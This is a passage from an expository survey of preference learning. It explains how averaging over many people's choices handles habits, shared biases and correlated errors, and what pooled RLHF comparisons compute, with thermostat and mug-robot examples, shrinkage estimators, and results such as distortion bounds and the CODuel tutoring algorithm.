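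An algorithm can sometimes do better in easier cases. Imagine three dinners that score as follows on taste and speed:

| Dinner | Taste | Speed | Total if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty but slow | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Quick but dull | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The common weights are 1 for taste and 1 for speed, so the balanced dinner is best. But if each person's weights vary around these with a standard deviation of 1, only about 22% of people choose it and 39% choose each of the others, so choosing the most popular dinner gives the wrong answer. Noothigattu and colleagues searched for the common weights that would produce the observed split. In simulations of choices like this one, with 500 people, their method found the best option every time across a range of settings where that option was not the most popular. But the method has to know how people's weights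 vary around the common ones, including that the differences average zero, so it assumes that people share no bias.

The theorem guarantees much less if the teachers are not like-minded. If half of owners want their mugs by the kettle and half want them in a cabinet, a robot trained by feature matching puts them by the kettle half the time. The first guarantee still holds, but it only means that the robot does as well as a randomly chosen owner. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method for such cases that sorts demonstrations into groups and learns separate weights for each group, along with constraints that apply to everyone. Noothigattu and colleagues also warn that a machine may behave badly if its teachers' values are not centred on a reasonable moral system.

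### Biases that many people share

Averaging removes habits only to the extent that they skew people's choices in different directions, and many well-known biases skew them in the same direction. Present bias, the pull of immediate rewards, is one example. If most people put off dull tasks, as Alice did with her paper, the average person finishes late, and a robot that learns from the average will plan for late finishes.

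Recruiting a more varied sample may not help much. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* tested 3,194 people in several countries for up to ten biases and found no significant differences between countries in how often people showed them. The rates could still differ, but this result gives little reason to expect one country's biases to cancel another's. People also tend to underestimate large quantities, and Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) note in *Crowd control* that showing people randomly chosen estimates from others does not reduce this bias.

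Even careless answers may err in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings that developers use to train chatbots. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two groups should have had similar averages. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This does not show that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better chatbot.

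### Copying and shared defaults

People also pick up habits from one another, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the variance of an average when every pair of people has the same correlation χ:

v[1 + (n − 1)χ] / n

Here v is the variance for one person, which was 3 in the thermostat example. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 0.33, compared with 0.03 if there were no correlation, and it stays above 0.3 however many people the robot observes. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit as an effective number of independent people, which is about ten for a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1.

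This limit applies to the variance of the average, and a majority vote can do better. Suppose everybody copies the same person on one question in ten and answers independently on the rest, with each person right 70% of the time. The effective number of people is still at most ten, but the majority of a large crowd is right about 97% of the time, because copying affects only a tenth of the questions.

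Shared defaults have a similar effect to copying. If thermostats leave the factory set to 21 degrees and most owners never change the setting, readings from thousands of homes mostly reflect one manufacturer's decision. Working conditions could also push many people's judgments in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this possibility for people who rate chatbot answers.

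Evidence is mixed on whether social influence makes groups less accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people move their estimates towards the common values when they see what others estimated. If the group started out biased, its estimates then cluster more tightly around the wrong answer. However, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites several studies in which social influence improved people's estimates.

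### Why a larger sample gives false confidence

A robot that assumes there is no shared bias will usually report a 95% interval, meaning a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Suppose it knows the variances in the thermostat example but does not know that people on average set the dial one degree too high. Its interval gets narrower as it observes more people, but the centre stays about a degree off:

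| Number of people | Width of the interval either side | Chance that it contains μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 degrees | 91% |
| 4 | 1.7 degrees | 79% |
| 25 | 0.7 degrees | 18% |
| 100 | 0.3 degrees | under 0.01% |

The expected squared error of the robot's estimate has fallen from 4 to 1.03. But the robot's confidence has grown far more than its accuracy, so it has less reason to ask questions or look for other evidence.

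Large surveys have failed in this way. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, studied a survey with about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 the survey put the share of American adults with at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine at 70%, when the official figure was 53%. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Another survey, with about 1,000 responses per wave, tracked the official figure well. The large survey's error came from who answered rather than from the respondents' habits, but averaging removes neither kind of bias.

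Agreement can mislead in the same way when errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variables that determined their answers, all 14 were wrong about once in 67 questions.

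Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the group. Bradley and colleagues had official vaccination records for this. In the simulations in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026), the AI judges all had the same bias, and a few hundred human ratings were enough to correct for it. Those simulations treated human judgement as the standard, so they don't show how to correct a bias that the humans share.

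### Whether differences between people separate habits from wants

A robot cannot identify habits just by looking for behaviour that differs from everyone else's, because people may also differ in what they want. With repeated readings from many people, it can estimate the overall average μ + b̄, the variance between people τ² + κ², and the noise σ², but it cannot separate either sum into wants and habits. In the thermostat example, it would find a variance of 2 between people, which could come equally from wants and habits, from wants alone, or from habits alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore remains however many people the robot observes.

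The robot can still learn that someone is unusual. If the average setting is 21 degrees, a person who steadily keeps the room at 25 is 2.8 standard deviations away, and only about one person in 200 is that far out in either direction. The robot may then have good reason to ask about the setting, since the person may have misread the dial or have poor circulation and want a warm room.

Knowing how people's circumstances differ helps more. If owners leave the knives out only on days when they worked late, tiredness is a likely explanation. The robot still has to assume, though, that people's behaviour when rested better reflects what they want.

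Unusual behaviour can also be a sensible response to circumstances. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* reports that people in Turkey discounted future money substantially more than people in other countries, and cites evidence that discounting is much higher where inflation is extreme. When prices are rising quickly, money next year buys much less than money today, so it makes sense to take the money now. A machine that knew only the international average might mistake this behaviour for an especially strong present bias.

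An unusual person can even be right about what everyone wants. In the dinner example, only the 22% who choose the balanced meal are choosing what is best by the common weights. The same may be true of moral questions. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a machine that treated unusual views as mistakes would have treated the abolitionists' views as mistakes.

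## What averaging over many people loses

Suppose people's habits have cancelled out in the average, and the robot's maker knows μ exactly. A robot that sets every thermostat to μ still misses each owner's θ by the difference between θ and μ, so the expected squared error across owners is τ². If preferred temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, about a third of owners get a room that is more than 2 degrees too warm or too cold for them. Observing more people would not reduce this error, because the estimate of μ is already right.

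### One choice for everyone or one for each person

The loss is easier to calculate when there are only two options, A and B. Let z be the chance that a given person prefers A on a given occasion, and let E[ ] stand for an average over people. A robot that has to make the same choice for everyone should pick whichever option people prefer more often overall. It then gives people what they prefer on this share of occasions:

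max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

A robot that knows each person's z can pick the better option for each of them, which changes the share to

E[max(z, 1 − z)]

Suppose option A is keeping the mugs by the kettle. If 60% of owners prefer this 90% of the time and the other 40% prefer it 10% of the time, then E[z] is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A robot that puts everyone's mugs by the kettle is right 58% of the time, and one that follows each group's usual preference is right 90% of the time. The difference of 32 percentage points is the value of personalisation.

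The second share cannot be lower than the first, because a robot that knows each person's z can ignore it. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about AI agents that carry out longer tasks. Their example is a day trip to Tokyo, for which one user wants museums and another wants anime.

However, personalisation only helps when the best choice differs from person to person. If 60% of owners have a z of 0.9 and the rest have a z of 0.6, both formulas give 0.78 even though the owners differ, because the kettle is the better guess for all of them.

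The formula also assumes that the robot knows z. Suppose it watches each owner choose once and repeats that choice forever. With the first set of owners, it is right 82% of the time, still far better than 58%. With the second set, it is right only 70% of the time, so treating everyone alike would have been better.

Finally, z describes what people choose, so part of the measured gain may come from serving their habits.

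### Averages in many dimensions

A person can easily be close to average in one respect, but very few are close to average in many at once. Daniels (1952) showed this in *The "Average Man"?* with body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. Daniels chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as approximately average on one of them if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which on most measurements included roughly the middle 25% to 30% of men. Daniels then went through the measurements one at a time, keeping only the men who were still average.

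The last column below shows how many men would have remained if the ten measurements were unrelated. It comes from multiplying the shares of all the men who were average on each measurement.

| Measurement | Men remaining | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
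| Hips | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

More men remained at most stages than the last column predicts, because tall men tend to have long arms and legs. Even so, nobody was average on all ten measurements. Daniels also checked one of the last two men on 100 other measurements and found that only 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population.

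*A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with newer data and a slightly wider range. Three of 6,068 US military personnel, all men, were average on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians were. The military sample included both sexes, but no women were left after the sixth measurement, so an average over a mixed group can suit one part of it better than another.

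The same arithmetic applies to a household robot with ten settings, where each default suits 70% of owners. If the preferences are unrelated, only about 3% of owners will like all ten defaults. If each of k preferences has variance τ² across people, using the average for all of them gives a total expected squared error of kτ².

How much this matters depends on how much harm a poor fit does. A man whose sleeve length is slightly outside Daniels's range could still wear an average jacket, so the study shows that average men are rare, but not how badly average clothes would fit everyone else. Sometimes one design can suit nearly everybody if it is not based on the average. Daniels pointed out that a doorway built for a man of average height would make about half of the men stoop, whereas one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% of them walk through upright. This approach does not work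 for room temperature, because a room can be too warm as well as too cold.

### Group findings and individual people

A pattern across people may not hold for any one of them. People who feel the cold may own more blankets and keep the heating higher, so households with more heating tend to have more blankets. But each owner probably uses fewer blankets when the heating is up. A robot that applied the household pattern to a single owner would bring a blanket whenever the owner turned up the heating.

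Fisher and colleagues investigated this problem in 2018 by comparing correlations between people with correlations within the same person in six samples. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that the two differed clearly, and that the variance was up to four times larger in individuals than in groups. Between people, fear and avoidance had only positive correlations, meaning that more fearful people avoided more. Within individuals, the correlations varied much more. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

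*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives a similar example. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals, the relationship between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. Group results apply to individuals only under a condition called ergodicity, which roughly means that the same process operates in everyone and does not change over time.

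These studies concern emotions and hormones, not household preferences, so we can't use them to estimate how often a robot would make this kind of mistake. They do show that a population average can misrepresent how a person's behaviour changes from day to day, as well as how that person compares with others.

### What training on pooled comparisons computes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out what developers get when they fit one reward function to pooled comparisons from raters who differ in ways that the training data do not record. They proved that the fitted reward function ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of an option is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the other options:

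BC(a) = average over b of P(a chosen over b)

The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of options is equally likely to come up. Training adjusts the score r(a) until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the number of wins that option a actually has. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the options with the most wins must end up with the highest scores.

A win counts the same however much the rater cares about it. Suppose a robot could play music while it cleans. Of 100 people, 60 would gain 1 unit from the music and 40 would lose 10. The average value of the music is

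(60 × 1 − 40 × 10) / 100 = −3.4

If everyone picks whichever option is better for them, music wins 60% of comparisons. The fitted reward function therefore scores music about 0.4 higher than silence, and the robot plays it.

Random mistakes in people's choices can reveal some of the lost intensity, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. Under the noisy-rational model, the 60 people who gain 1 unit choose music 73% of the time, and the others almost never do. Music then wins 44% of comparisons, and the robot correctly stays quiet. But if the 60 people gain 3 units each, they choose music 95% of the time, so it wins 57% of comparisons and the robot plays it, even though its average value is −2.2.

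*Distributional Preference Learning* gives a more realistic example, in which a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

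Giving more weight to intense preferences also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The calculation also assumes that one person's loss of 10 is on the same scale as another's gain of 1, and people's choices alone do not establish that.

A developer can find out where raters disagree by training a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without indicating which standard applied. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model rated the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that estimated ranges and judged each answer by the bottom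 of its range. The second model was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers, at 66% compared with 68%.

### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no training method can always recover the average value from the same data. They assumed that people belong to types with different reward functions and that the comparisons are anonymous. With at least two types and two options, no method can, in general, learn even the ranking of options by average reward.

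They argue that average reward is nevertheless the natural goal when a system has to behave the same way for everyone. Their example of what can go wrong concerns the length of summaries, with three equally common types of reader:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
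| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they have the highest Borda count because they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". This is not obviously bad, since nobody gets 0 from a medium summary. A developer who cared most about the worst-off reader might choose this outcome deliberately, but pooled training produces it without anyone deciding to.

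The result can also depend on which options the developer compares. In another of the paper's examples, which has three possible answers, increasing the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not fix this.

Shirali and colleagues found that if the developer knows that two comparisons came from the same person, it can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. They also found that if someone of every type judges every pair, a method that trains the chatbot directly, without separate reward functions, can learn the right behaviour. However, it can only use the pairs on which all the types agree, so it wastes much of the data.

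Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much people could lose in the worst case. They measured this by distortion:

distortion = best achievable average value / average value that the training method achieves

A distortion of 2 means that people on average get half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assumed that every option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own values and a common noise parameter β (the higher it is, the fewer the slips). If each person makes one comparison, then with enough options no method can guarantee a distortion below

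(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For large β, the limit is about β/2. If people choose a worthless option over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which every option wins half of its comparisons, even though one option has a higher average value than the rest. In an example with β at 4.6, this special option has a value of 1 for 19% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other option has a value of 0.1 for the other 81% and 0 for the first group. The special option's average value is about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others. But the majority's less reliable choices against it are numerous enough to exactly balance the minority's reliable choices for it, so a training method can find it only by luck.

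How close a method comes to the limit depends on how it combines the comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, reaches that limit exactly. The usual method of fitting one reward function does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about β when β is large. Its worst case grows exponentially with β when developers keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour during training, as they normally do. If the pairs for comparison are chosen in certain uneven ways, its distortion has no upper bound.

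These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. A method that could recommend different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

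Brodkey and colleagues also show why knowing people's groups can help so much. If half of people want only the first of two answers and the other half want only the second, any policy that treats everyone alike has an average value of 1/2, while one that can tell the groups apart achieves 1. But if the groups are unrelated to what people want, knowing them doesn't improve the worst case.

### An experiment with Facebook pages

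An AI agent that chooses on people's behalf may also make them more alike. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this using old profiles of 1,000 US Facebook users. For each user, they made 50 pairs of pages the user already followed and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose one page from each pair. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised agent was given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their status updates.

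The researchers counted a set of choices as more distinctive when fewer people in the dataset followed the chosen pages. Compared with picking at random from each pair, the generic agent's choices were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive and the personalised agent's were 0.08 less distinctive, so personalisation removed more than half of the effect.

Both effects are small, and the experiment does not show that either agent chose badly. A random pick is a useful baseline for popularity, but it does not show which page the user liked more. In this dataset, Eminem's page had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf's had 69. Someone who followed both might well have preferred Eminem, and then an agent that chose the more popular page would have been right.

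Personalisation also had the drawback of reducing variety. The personalised agent's choices covered a narrower range of topics than the random picks, by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. The personalised agent seems to have kept choosing whatever was most typical of each user.

In a second study, Matz and colleagues compared the agents' choices with the films, books and podcasts that 348 people chose for themselves. The generic agent again chose much more popular items than people did. But the personalised agent's choices were more distinctive than people's own, by 0.74 standard deviations, and less varied on one of two measures. An agent can therefore exaggerate what is unusual about someone as well as reduce it.

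### The case against aggregation and the problem of noise

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that developers should stop training chatbots for an average user. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a chatbot trained on the pooled data will be direct with everyone. Someone with minority preferences on formality, detail and style would get a chatbot that is wrong for them on all three. The raters are also mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so their average may not describe the people who use the chatbot.

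Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly to chatbot training, and uses it to support the more modest point that any way of combining preferences involves a value judgement. In the summary example, for instance, someone has to decide whether the average reader matters more than the worst-off one.

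Gârbacea also argues, less convincingly, that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. An option that everyone chooses gets a much higher score than its rival, whereas an even split gives the two options equal scores. But the scores are also equal when nobody cares either way, so they do not distinguish indifference from an even split between people with strong opposite preferences.

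One objection Gârbacea considers is that pooled training already works well enough for hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing better to compare it with, and that overall satisfaction can hide poor service to minorities. Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. That is true if the system knows what each person wants, but a system that guesses from a single choice can serve people worse than a shared default, as with the second set of mug owners.

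The most relevant objection is that some disagreement is noise. People's preferences shift with mood and wording, and what they say often contradicts what they do, so a system that adapts to every difference may become erratic. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that others should change with the situation. On this view, instability is a reason to model each person better rather than return to averaging.

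The objection has some theoretical support. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that if the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every option, pooled training ranks the options correctly by their average value. In that case, averaging is the right way to deal with disagreement between raters.

A developer cannot tell from pooled data alone whether owners disagree with one another or are all nearly indifferent. In the first mug example, 58% of all choices favour the kettle because two groups of owners have opposite preferences. The figure would also be 58% if every owner were nearly indifferent, with a z of 0.58. Personalisation would raise the robot's score by 32 percentage points in the first population but not at all in the second.

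Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two populations. Owners would give the same answer both times in 82% of cases in the first population but only 51% in the second, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A developer who keeps anonymous data with one answer per person loses the evidence needed to judge whether personalisation is worthwhile.

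## Combining one person's data with everyone else's

A robot can use repeated observations of the same people to estimate how much people differ from one another and how much each person varies from day to day. It can then calculate from these estimates how much weight to give a new owner's data relative to everyone else's. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves each person's estimate part of the way towards the population average. Shrinkage is more accurate on average than using either source alone, but it can be less accurate for people with unusual preferences. The calculation also changes if some of the differences between people are habits.

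### How much weight one person's data should get

Suppose first that nobody has habits, so κ² is zero. The robot knows the population mean μ and has m thermostat readings from a new owner, with an average of x̄. It estimates the owner's want as

estimate = μ + w(x̄ − μ)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w at 0 the robot gives everyone μ, and with w at 1 it ignores the population. The estimate misses θ for two reasons: it leaves out part of the owner's real difference from μ, and it lets in part of the noise. Across owners, the expected squared error is

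(1 − w)²τ² + w²σ²/m

Raising w reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

If τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and the robot has four readings from its owner, the noise in the owner's average has a variance of 1. This equals the variance of wants between people, so w is one half. If the population mean is 21 degrees and the owner's readings average 23, the robot chooses 22. The expected squared error is 0.5 with the combination, compared with 1 when the robot uses either the owner's average or the population mean alone.

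| Readings | Weight on own data | Error, own data alone | Error, population average alone | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

In this example, the population average counts as much as σ²/τ² = 4 readings from the owner. If people differed less, with τ² = 0.1, it would count as much as 40. A robot should therefore need more evidence to conclude that an owner keeps their toothbrush somewhere odd than to conclude the same about a phone charger, because people vary less in where they keep toothbrushes.

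### Stein's theorem and hierarchical Bayes

A real robot has to estimate μ and τ² from other people's data, but a theorem that the statistician Charles Stein proved in 1956 suggests that the advantage survives. Stein and his student Willard James later improved the method. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls it "the single most striking result of post-World War II statistical theory". Suppose we have an average for each of at least four people, all equally noisy, with normally distributed noise. Moving every average towards the group's average, by an amount calculated from the data, gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone. This holds whatever the people's real values are, even if they don't follow a normal distribution.

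The standard example comes from baseball. Early in the 1970 season, Carl Morris recorded the batting averages of 18 players who had each batted 45 times. Their overall average was 0.265, meaning a hit in 26.5% of attempts. Shrinking each player's average about four-fifths of the way towards 0.265 gave much better predictions for the rest of the season. *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) reports a total squared error of 0.027 for the shrunken averages, compared with 0.086 for the players' own averages.

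The method depends on a good estimate of how much people differ, and 18 people is a small sample for estimating that. *Learning from a lot* (2017) tested a similar method on the best hitter in the group, Roberto Clemente, who batted 0.346 for the rest of the season. With the spread estimated from the 18 players, the method predicted 0.271. Adding 10,000 simulated players improved that estimate and raised the prediction to 0.293.

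Preferences usually involve several quantities at once, such as the weights in the formula for a tidy room. Market researchers handle these with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates the distribution of preferences in a population and each person's own preferences together. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the formula for the case with normal distributions:

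estimate = (I − B) × (estimate from the person's own data) + B × μ

B = (I + ΣXᵀX/σ²)⁻¹

Here μ is a list of average weights, X records the features of the options the person faced, I is the identity matrix and Σ describes how the weights vary across people. For a single quantity observed m times, XᵀX is m and Σ is τ², so I − B becomes the w above. With several quantities, Σ also includes the correlations between them. If people who want mugs within reach usually want their pans within reach too, the robot can learn something about where a person wants pans from where they want mugs. The formula is only approximate when the data are choices between options.

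Liu and Zhang tested hierarchical Bayes on the purchases of 98 yogurt shoppers choosing among four brands, holding back each shopper's last three purchases. A model that gave everyone the same preferences predicted 47.6% of these correctly, while hierarchical Bayes predicted 74.5%. Its accuracy rose from 62.4% for shoppers with five to ten recorded purchases to 94.9% for those with more than 40.

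### When some of the differences are habits

The calculation changes if part of the difference between people is habit. What follows is an illustration derived from the thermostat notation, not a finding from a study. Suppose that habits have variance κ² across people, average out to zero (b̄ = 0) and are independent of wants. An owner's average reading now differs from μ because of wants, habits and noise, and only the first of these should change the robot's estimate. The best weight becomes

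w = τ² / (τ² + κ² + σ²/m)

With κ² = 1 and the other numbers as before, the weight after four readings is one third, and the expected squared error is 0.67. More readings shrink the noise term but not κ², so the weight never exceeds one half. If the owner's readings have averaged 25 degrees for ten years and the population mean is 21, the robot's best estimate of what the owner wants is 23 degrees, because on average half of such a gap is habit.

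In this example, shrinkage protects the robot against over-fitting to its owner. The squared error would approach 1, the variance of habits, if the robot used only the owner's readings, but it approaches 0.5 with the combined estimate. Shrinkage protects only against habits that differ between people, because the population average includes any habit they share.

But the robot has to know τ² and κ² separately to choose the weight, and it can learn only their sum from behaviour, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. For a sum of 2, the table shows the expected squared error after unlimited observation when wants and habits each account for half of the variance, and when wants account for all of it.

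| What the robot does | Half wants, half habits | All wants |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that half is habit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Assumes that all of it is wants | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the owner and uses μ | 1 | 2 |

A wrong guess in either direction adds a penalty of 0.5. In the first column, a robot that treats every difference as a preference does no better than one that ignores its owner completely.

Tuning the robot to predict behaviour would quietly settle the matter in favour of the second row. The best weight for predicting the owner's next reading is

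(τ² + κ²) / (τ² + κ² + σ²/m)

because a habit is as useful as a want for this purpose. After four readings this weight is two thirds, twice the best weight for estimating the want. The yogurt test also rewards a model for predicting habits. To estimate the split, the robot's designers need other evidence, such as owners' answers about what they want or readings from days when they were rested.

### The cost to people with unusual preferences

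Shrinkage reduces the average error, but some people would do better without it. Go back to the case without habits, with four readings and a weight of one half, and consider an owner whose want is three standard deviations from the mean. The robot moves the estimate halfway to the mean, which puts it 1.5 degrees off on average. The expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × 3² + w² × 1 = 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5

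compared with 1 from the owner's data alone. An owner whose want is exactly average gets an error of only 0.25. In this example, shrinkage helps everyone within about 1.7 standard deviations of the mean, which is 92% of people if wants are normally distributed, and the other 8% pay for it.

Without habits, the extra error from shrinkage fades as the robot learns more about the owner. After 100 readings, the expected squared error for the unusual owner is 0.050 with shrinkage and 0.040 without. With κ² = 1, the extra error remains even after unlimited observation. The robot still ignores half of what makes this owner different, and the expected squared error stays at 2.5, compared with 1 from the owner's readings alone. The correction that keeps the robot from learning an ordinary owner's habits therefore also prevents it from fully learning an unusual owner's preferences.

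Efron named this the "Clemente problem". Clemente had batted 0.400 when Morris collected the data, and shrinkage lowered his predicted average to 0.294, although baseball fans already knew he was exceptional. He batted 0.346 for the rest of the season, so the shrinkage estimate was 0.052 too low and his early average was 0.054 too high. The example shows that shrinkage can pull the estimate for an exceptional person too far towards everyone else's, although in this case ignoring the other players would have been no better.

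Assuming a normal distribution pulls extreme cases strongly towards the mean. Very unusual people are so rare in a normal distribution that noise is always a likely part of the explanation for an extreme reading, and everyone's estimate moves towards the mean by the same fraction. Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, replaced the normal distribution with heavier-tailed distributions, in which extreme people are more common. They matched the distributions so that the middle half of people covered the same range in each.

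Suppose an owner's four readings average 27 degrees and the population mean is 21. The normal distribution gives an estimate of 24. A double-exponential distribution limits the pull toward the mean to about one degree here, so the estimate is about 26. A Cauchy distribution has even heavier tails, and its pull weakens as the owner's readings get further from the mean, so the estimate is about 26.6. When the readings are near the mean, both alternatives pull the estimate toward it slightly more than the normal distribution does. On the baseball data, Pericchi and Pérez found that heavier tails reduced the prediction error by up to 7%, though 18 players are too few to show much.

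Assuming heavier tails for people's wants helps if extreme readings usually come from extreme wants. It could make things worse if people's wants are fairly similar and a few owners have misread the dial. In that case, people's habits in using the dial have the heavier tails, and the robot should discount an extreme reading more than an ordinary one.

Another remedy is to replace the single average with several. Suppose half of owners want about 19 degrees and half want about 23, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. A robot that assumes one normal distribution pulls its estimate for every owner towards 21, which hardly anyone wants. With four readings, its expected squared error is 0.81. A robot that models the two groups separately can infer which one the owner probably belongs to and shrink its estimate towards that group's mean, which reduces the error to 0.48. This helps people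 who are unusual overall but typical of some group, though it does little for someone who resembles nobody else.

### An algorithm that checks whether borrowing helps

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas combined several of these ideas in an algorithm called CODuel (*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, October 2026). They tested it on a chatbot that tutors students in mathematics using six teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and leading questions. Each student asks 24 questions and, for each one, picks the better of two answers in different styles. The chatbot starts with no data about any student, and no student returns.

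CODuel describes a student by seven numbers. Six say how much the student likes each style, and the seventh says how closely the student's choices follow a separate model's ratings of which styles suit each question. The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the student's choices. The algorithm then does three things:

- **It learns a population model.** After each session, it fits a mixture of up to 16 normal distributions to the earlier students' choices. It also keeps one broad distribution for students unlike any seen so far. After n students, this has a weight of at least 20/(20 + n), which is half after 20 students and about 5% after 350. A new student starts from the whole mixture, and each choice shifts weight towards the parts that predicted it well.
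- **It chooses which answers to compare.** Showing the two styles that currently look best would serve the student well on this question, but another pair might reveal more about the student. The algorithm adds the expected loss on the current question to the expected loss on the remaining ones after each possible choice, and picks the pair with the smallest total.
- **It checks whether other people's data help.** A second learner uses only the current student's choices. Before each choice, both learners predict it. An "evidence gate" lets the population model choose the answers only after at least eight completed sessions, and only while its average advantage in prediction exceeds half a standard error. Otherwise the second learner chooses.

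Language models played the students, following written descriptions of what each student wanted. Puech and colleagues measured how far both displayed answers fell short of the best available one. A score of 0 means doing no better than random pairs of styles, and 100 means always showing the two best. The researchers ran three tests with 350 students each. The first reused eight profiles across students, the second gave each student a different combination of traits, and the third added personal quirks, such as disliking numbered lists.

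| Method | Eight profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all students | 17 | 31 | 33 |
| Each student learned separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Shrinkage towards a learned average | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best settings for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

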